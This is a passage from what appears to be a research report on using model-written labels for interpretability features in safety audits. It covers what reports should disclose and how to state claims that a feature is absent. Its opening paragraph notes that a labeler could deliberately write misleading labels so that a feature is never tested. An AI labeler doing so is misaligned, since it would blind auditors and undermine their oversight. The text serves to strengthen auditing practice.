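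Treating labels as leads and then testing them is a good way to support claims that something is present, as long as the test doesn't depend on the same label or on a scorer that shares the labeler's mistakes. It doesn't help with claims that something is absent, because a feature with a harmless-sounding label never gets tested. A labeler could exploit this weakness by deliberately writing misleading labels.

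None of these studies documents a wrong label leading to a wrong safety claim about a released model. The closest case is in the work of Li and colleagues, where wrong labels made a new tool look worse than it was. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. People usually discover a false alarm when they follow it up, but they might notice a feature that an audit missed only after the model caused harm, and even then investigators might not trace the failure to a label.

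### What to disclose with a label

Readers can judge a safety claim much better if they know where its labels came from. The table lists what a report should state, using the labels from Diwan and colleagues' speech study as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler | Model, version and prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a checklist of voice and recording qualities |
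| Examples | Dataset, number, activation range and contrast examples | Five strongly activating and five inactive clips per feature, from 218,400 utterances |
| Scorer | Model, tests, pass marks and baselines | The same Gemini model; 92 of 500 SAE features and 17 of 500 random directions passed three tests |
| Human check | Number of features, raters' task, result and guessing level | 100 features with ten clips each; 64.4% correct for features that passed, against 50% for guessing |
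| Error estimate | Likely share of wrong labels, and the rater error rate | Neither reported |

When auditors claim that a model lacks a feature, they should also state how many features they searched, which terms they used, and how often the same search finds features known to matter. They can identify such features without labels, for example by steering or by measuring their properties. If the search finds 14 of 20, its estimated success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. The auditors could then write that they searched 10,000 labels for an impersonation feature and found none, using a search that had missed 6 of 20 known features, instead of writing that the model has no such feature.
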